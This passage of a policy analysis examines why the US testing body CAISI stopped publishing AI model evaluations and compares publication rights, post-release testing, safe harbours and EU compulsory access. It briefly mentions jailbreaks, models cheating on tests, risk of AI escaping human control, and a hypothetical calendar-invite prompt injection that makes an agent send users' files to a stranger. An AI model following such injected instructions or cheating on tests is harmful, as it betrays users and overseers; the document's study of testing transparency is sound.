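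The letters show that members of both parties wanted CAISI to publish more about Chinese models. Budd's request was broad enough to include American models, but the published work he praised was about DeepSeek. Khanna's detailed questions about test results concerned Kimi K3 and other Chinese models. Neither man asked for results on any particular American model. CAISI's staff could therefore expect more thanks from Congress for another report on DeepSeek than for one on GPT-6 Astra, even if no developer or White House official had pressured them.

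### Whether publication would help attackers

The administration does not appear to have publicly explained the June pause. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials acted as concern grew that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Next Web reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and national security officials argued that intelligence agencies should examine such models before release.

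A publication would help an attacker most if it included a jailbreak that still works, since the attacker could copy it. A statement that one model answers dangerous questions more often than another would help less, though an attacker could use it to choose a model. An overall score on a hacking test would help least. It might persuade a criminal or a foreign intelligence service that a model is worth stealing, but most of them would learn as much from the developer's announcement.

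This gives officials a good reason to withhold working attacks on closed models, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. A similar concern may explain why the Kimi K3 assessment did not name the American models.

But CAISI's publications do not follow a consistent security policy. During the pause, its GLM-5.2 report named Mythos Preview and gave that model's hacking scores. The same report disclosed gaps in GLM-5.2's safeguards, which an attacker could exploit at once by downloading the weights. A cautious official would worry more about these results than about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had already fixed.

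CAISI still has a good argument for publishing GLM-5.2's weaknesses, because businesses running the model need to know about them and serious attackers would probably find them without CAISI. The same argument applies to many results about American models. UK AISI had published Mythos Preview's hacking results in April, so officials in an allied government with similar worries about cyberattacks evidently thought the benefits were worth the risk.

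Security also can't explain why CAISI stopped publishing on political bias, since a model's answers about human rights don't help anyone break into a network. Neither do many other results CAISI could report about American models, such as their cost, their mistakes in ordinary programming, or their tendency to cheat on tests.

Secret testing has its own risks. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) questions whether the agencies in charge can do the work, noting that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Outsiders who can't see the results won't find out if the testing is poor. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objects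 that even the August framework is open only to the companies taking part.

### How the explanations fit the dates

CAISI's evaluations fall into five periods:

| Period | Evaluations of Chinese models | Evaluations of American models |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | None | Two |
| January to August 2025 | None, although CAISI had tested R1 | None |
| September 2025 to May 2026 | Three | None, apart from the short notice of September 2025 |
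| June to 23 July 2026 | Two, without censorship results | None |
| 24 July to 8 November 2026 | None | None |

The June 2026 pause came too late to explain why CAISI stopped publishing evaluations of American models. CAISI had published the last one on 18 December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office. On his first day, Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order, which NIST had cited as part of the basis for the testing agreements. The change of government therefore fits the timing well. There is no known instruction from early 2025 to stop publishing about American models, but the R1 episode shows that the Commerce Department's leaders were already deciding what the institute could release.

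The Action Plan explains the third period best, at least for Chinese models. It can't explain why CAISI had stopped publishing about American models seven months before the plan existed. Stricter access terms might explain that if CAISI agreed to them early in 2025, but the only firm date for the renegotiated agreements is May 2026. Since NIST tied the new versions to the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Action Plan, any new limit on publication may have come from the government rather than the developers.

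The administration's dispute with Anthropic makes it less convincing that officials simply choose CAISI's publications for political effect. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from its newest models. Officials seeking political effect would have had a good reason to release a harsh report on Claude, yet CAISI published none. Confidentiality terms, fear of helping attackers, or a general reluctance to criticise American products could explain why.

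After 23 July 2026 CAISI stopped publishing evaluations of Chinese models too. Access terms can't explain this, because CAISI had no agreement with their developers. A White House pause is a better explanation. Officials had tied the pause to putting the executive order into effect, and they finished the framework that the order required at the start of August, but three months later CAISI had still not resumed publishing. By 8 November it had gone 108 days without a new evaluation, but 140 days had passed between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, when no pause was in force. The evidence that officials stopped CAISI deliberately therefore comes from the press reports rather than the length of the gap.

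## Access terms that would let testers publish more

New access terms could remove developers' restraints on testers, but they could not lift a White House pause on CAISI's reports. A developer can bind a tester to secrecy, withhold its next model, or close the account of a tester who examines a released model as a customer.

Developers have good reasons for wanting confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. A month later the company cut material from an outside assessment because the material might speed up other AI developers. That can be a safety concern too, because a rival that learns a training method could build a dangerous model sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards. But these reasons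 apply much more to methods and working attacks than to test scores.

### Publication rights agreed before testing

The most direct remedy for a duty of secrecy is to agree, before testing starts, on what the tester may publish. Anthropic's recent terms with METR, a non-profit evaluator, are an example. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

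The access terms let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, including a partial disagreement with Anthropic, but they also let Anthropic remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

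*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written earlier and under stricter terms, which let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. There were probably no redactions because the reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, and so had less confidential material to leave out than the November team, which saw extensive non-public data.

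Even a small difference between the private and public versions of a report can matter. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

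In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the public needs the evidence as well as an evaluator's verdict. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so others need to be able to check the evaluator's judgement. This objection to publishing only a verdict has less force for most of CAISI's work. A hijacking rate is itself evidence, and CAISI can publish it without describing how the developer built the model.

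A workable clause for a government tester might give the developer 45 days from the report of a flaw to fix it and request redactions, after which the tester could publish. The developer could remove only trade secrets and attacks that still worked, and would have to label each redaction with its reason. METR (2026) has already checked labels of this kind. In a March 2026 review concerning Opus 4.6, it examined five redactions, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety, and found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive.

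Redactions don't necessarily weaken a report. METR also redacted parts of its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, who works at METR, said that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions.

The main drawback of this option is less early access. A developer that dislikes the clause can refuse to sign, or send the model a few days before launch instead of a few weeks. Its engineers might also give less help with elicitation if a better test would mean a more alarming published score.

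A right to publish does little to ease a tester's fear of losing access to the next model. In the earlier formula, removing the penalty for breaking confidence raises the risk at which the tester withholds results only from 10% to 12.5%. A duty to publish every result on a fixed schedule would help more, because a developer could not blame the tester for choosing to publish a bad one, but it would also make developers more reluctant to sign.

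### A second test after release

A government tester could keep its pre-release findings confidential and have a second team test the model once it goes on sale. The second team would buy access like any other customer and have no duty to the developer to keep its results secret. It would need to work without knowing what the first team learned in confidence, or the developer could argue that the second team's report drew on protected information.

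METR's internal rules suggest that this separation is practical. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including who developed it, and they discuss it using codenames.

Testing after release can be quick. An essay in Just Security cites the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published a week after launch, as proof that the US government can work with allies and publish within days. The essay proposes standing joint assessments among close partners, building on a network of ten governments that already share their methods. The proposal is aimed at Chinese models, but the same partners could retest American ones.

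Paying for two teams would be harder. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. Transformer reported that the House bill to write CAISI into law would raise its funding only to $20 million, the most the appropriations committee's ceiling allowed. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million.

The second team would also get weaker results, because it would test under the usual customer limits and have no help with elicitation. If both teams worked for CAISI, the developer could still punish a harsh report by withholding its next model from the first team. Contracting the second team's work to a university would give CAISI some distance from the report, though perhaps not enough if CAISI had paid for the work.

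### Safe harbours for testers

A tester using a customer account may have to break the developer's terms of use, because those terms often forbid jailbreaking. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), in the form of two voluntary commitments by developers:

- A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, as long as the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws.
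- A technical safe harbour would stop a developer from closing researchers' accounts for doing that work.

The hard part is deciding who counts as acting in good faith. Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves at the time. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that companies not make the decision alone. Otherwise a company could read an embarrassing paper and then decide that its authors had never qualified for protection.

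For CAISI, protection from automatic account suspensions matters more than protection from lawsuits, since a developer is unlikely to sue the US government. CAISI could prevent suspensions by registering its accounts in advance, but the developer would then know which questions came from the government and could tune its filters to them. It would be better to keep the accounts anonymous and require the developer to restore any suspended account that CAISI later identified as its own. University researchers and small contractors would benefit more from protection from lawsuits, since they can't easily afford one.

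A safe harbour does not give anyone early access or switch off filters. Criminals could also pose as researchers, and a developer that hesitated before closing suspicious accounts would give them more time. Testers would often have to wait to publish while the developer fixed a flaw, because the legal protection depends on responsible disclosure.

### Compulsory access in the European Union

A law can stop a developer from withdrawing from testing, which contracts and promises can't. The European Union has such a law. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It may do so if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether a developer is obeying the Act. It may also investigate risks that could affect the whole Union, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific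 panel.

This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and entered into force on 10 August, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. In early December the rules were less than four months old, so their text was a better guide than how they had been applied.

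The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access as the developer's own employees. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously hinders the evaluation, which seems to rule out leaving filters on when the Commission wants to measure full capability. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the testers' activity, so it could use private test questions without showing them to the developer, even on a closed model.

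A developer that refuses access risks a fine. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings if the evidence points to a breach of the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. A developer therefore can't simply end the Commission's access after a harsh report, as it could with CAISI or UK AISI.

Outside experts who test for the Commission must still keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it may not disclose any such secrets in the documents it obtains for them. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation's results. American law would similarly protect many secrets that a company had to hand over.

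But in those proceedings the developer does not make the final decision on what is secret. The Commission can make it justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe every item it removed. If the developer does not, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. The Commission can also decide that the interest in disclosure overrides confidentiality. The developer then has a week to object, and the Commission may overrule the objection in a decision that gives reasons and takes effect at least a week later. CAISI and the developers could write a similar procedure into their agreements without any new law.

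Compulsory access also has drawbacks. A developer forced to give access may hand over only what the law requires and offer no advice on elicitation. The Commission must also weigh any contracts an outside expert has had with AI developers in the previous 12 months, which could count against the people with the most experience of testing unreleased models. Copying weights to another organisation's computers gives thieves a second target. To avoid an investigation, developers may delay launching in Europe or not launch there at all. Because Article 92 provides for investigations rather than routine checks before release, a model could be on sale for months before the Commission investigated it.

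### Amodei's proposal for American legislation

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five principles are risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders want to act on AI, but that the White House may resist.

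Mandatory testing would remove the threat of withdrawal in the United States too, but what the public learned would depend on who had to publish. Amodei argues that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public improves oversight. Under Anthropic's June framework, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would test their models, publish a summary of the results and issue regular risk reports, which The Decoder says would be due at least every six months. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient one.

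A developer's duty to publish a summary does not by itself give CAISI the right to publish its own results. The framework includes civil penalties for false statements, but a true summary can still omit important findings. Anthropic's statement that its speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two was consistent with its private central estimate, so a penalty for false statements would probably not have changed it. To make testers more open, a law would need to give them a right to publish that the developer could not waive or delay indefinitely.

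### One finding under four sets of terms

A hypothetical case shows how much the four options differ. A government tester receives a closed American model 30 days before launch. Ten days later, the tester finds that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation make the model's agent send a user's files to a stranger in 45% of 200 attempts. The developer adds a filter before launch, and the rate falls to 5%. If the developer controls publication, customers might read only that outside testers helped improve the model's security.

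| Terms | What the public learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publication right with a 45-day limit | The model's name, the 45% and 5% rates, and the type of attack, but not how the filter works | 25 days after launch |
| Second test by a separate team | The released product fails 8% of the time against the team's own attacks | 35 days after launch |
| Safe harbour | University researchers found a variant that worked 12% of the time | 85 days after launch, if anyone looks for it |
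| Compulsory access under EU rules | Possibly both original rates, without business secrets | 150 days after launch, if the Commission publishes |

The second test is assumed to take four weeks of work and a week of writing. The university researchers find their variant 40 days after launch and give the developer 45 days to fix it. In the European case, the scientific panel raises an alert after 30 days, though a hijacking flaw in one product might never prompt one. The Commission then needs 30 days to get access, 60 to test and 30 to settle confidentiality claims.

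Readers can count on learning the 45% rate only if the tester has the right to publish it. Customers no longer face that risk, but the figure shows how serious a flaw the developer's own testing missed. The second test checks whether the new filter works against attacks the developer has not seen. A tester with enough money should therefore want both the right to publish and the second test.

The publication right could also backfire. If the developer responded by giving access only ten days before launch, the tester would not find the flaw until launch day, and customers would be using the vulnerable product while the developer worked on the filter.

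If CAISI were the tester, another pause like the one in June 2026 could block the first two reports, whatever terms the developer had signed. It would not stop university researchers or the European Commission from publishing theirs.
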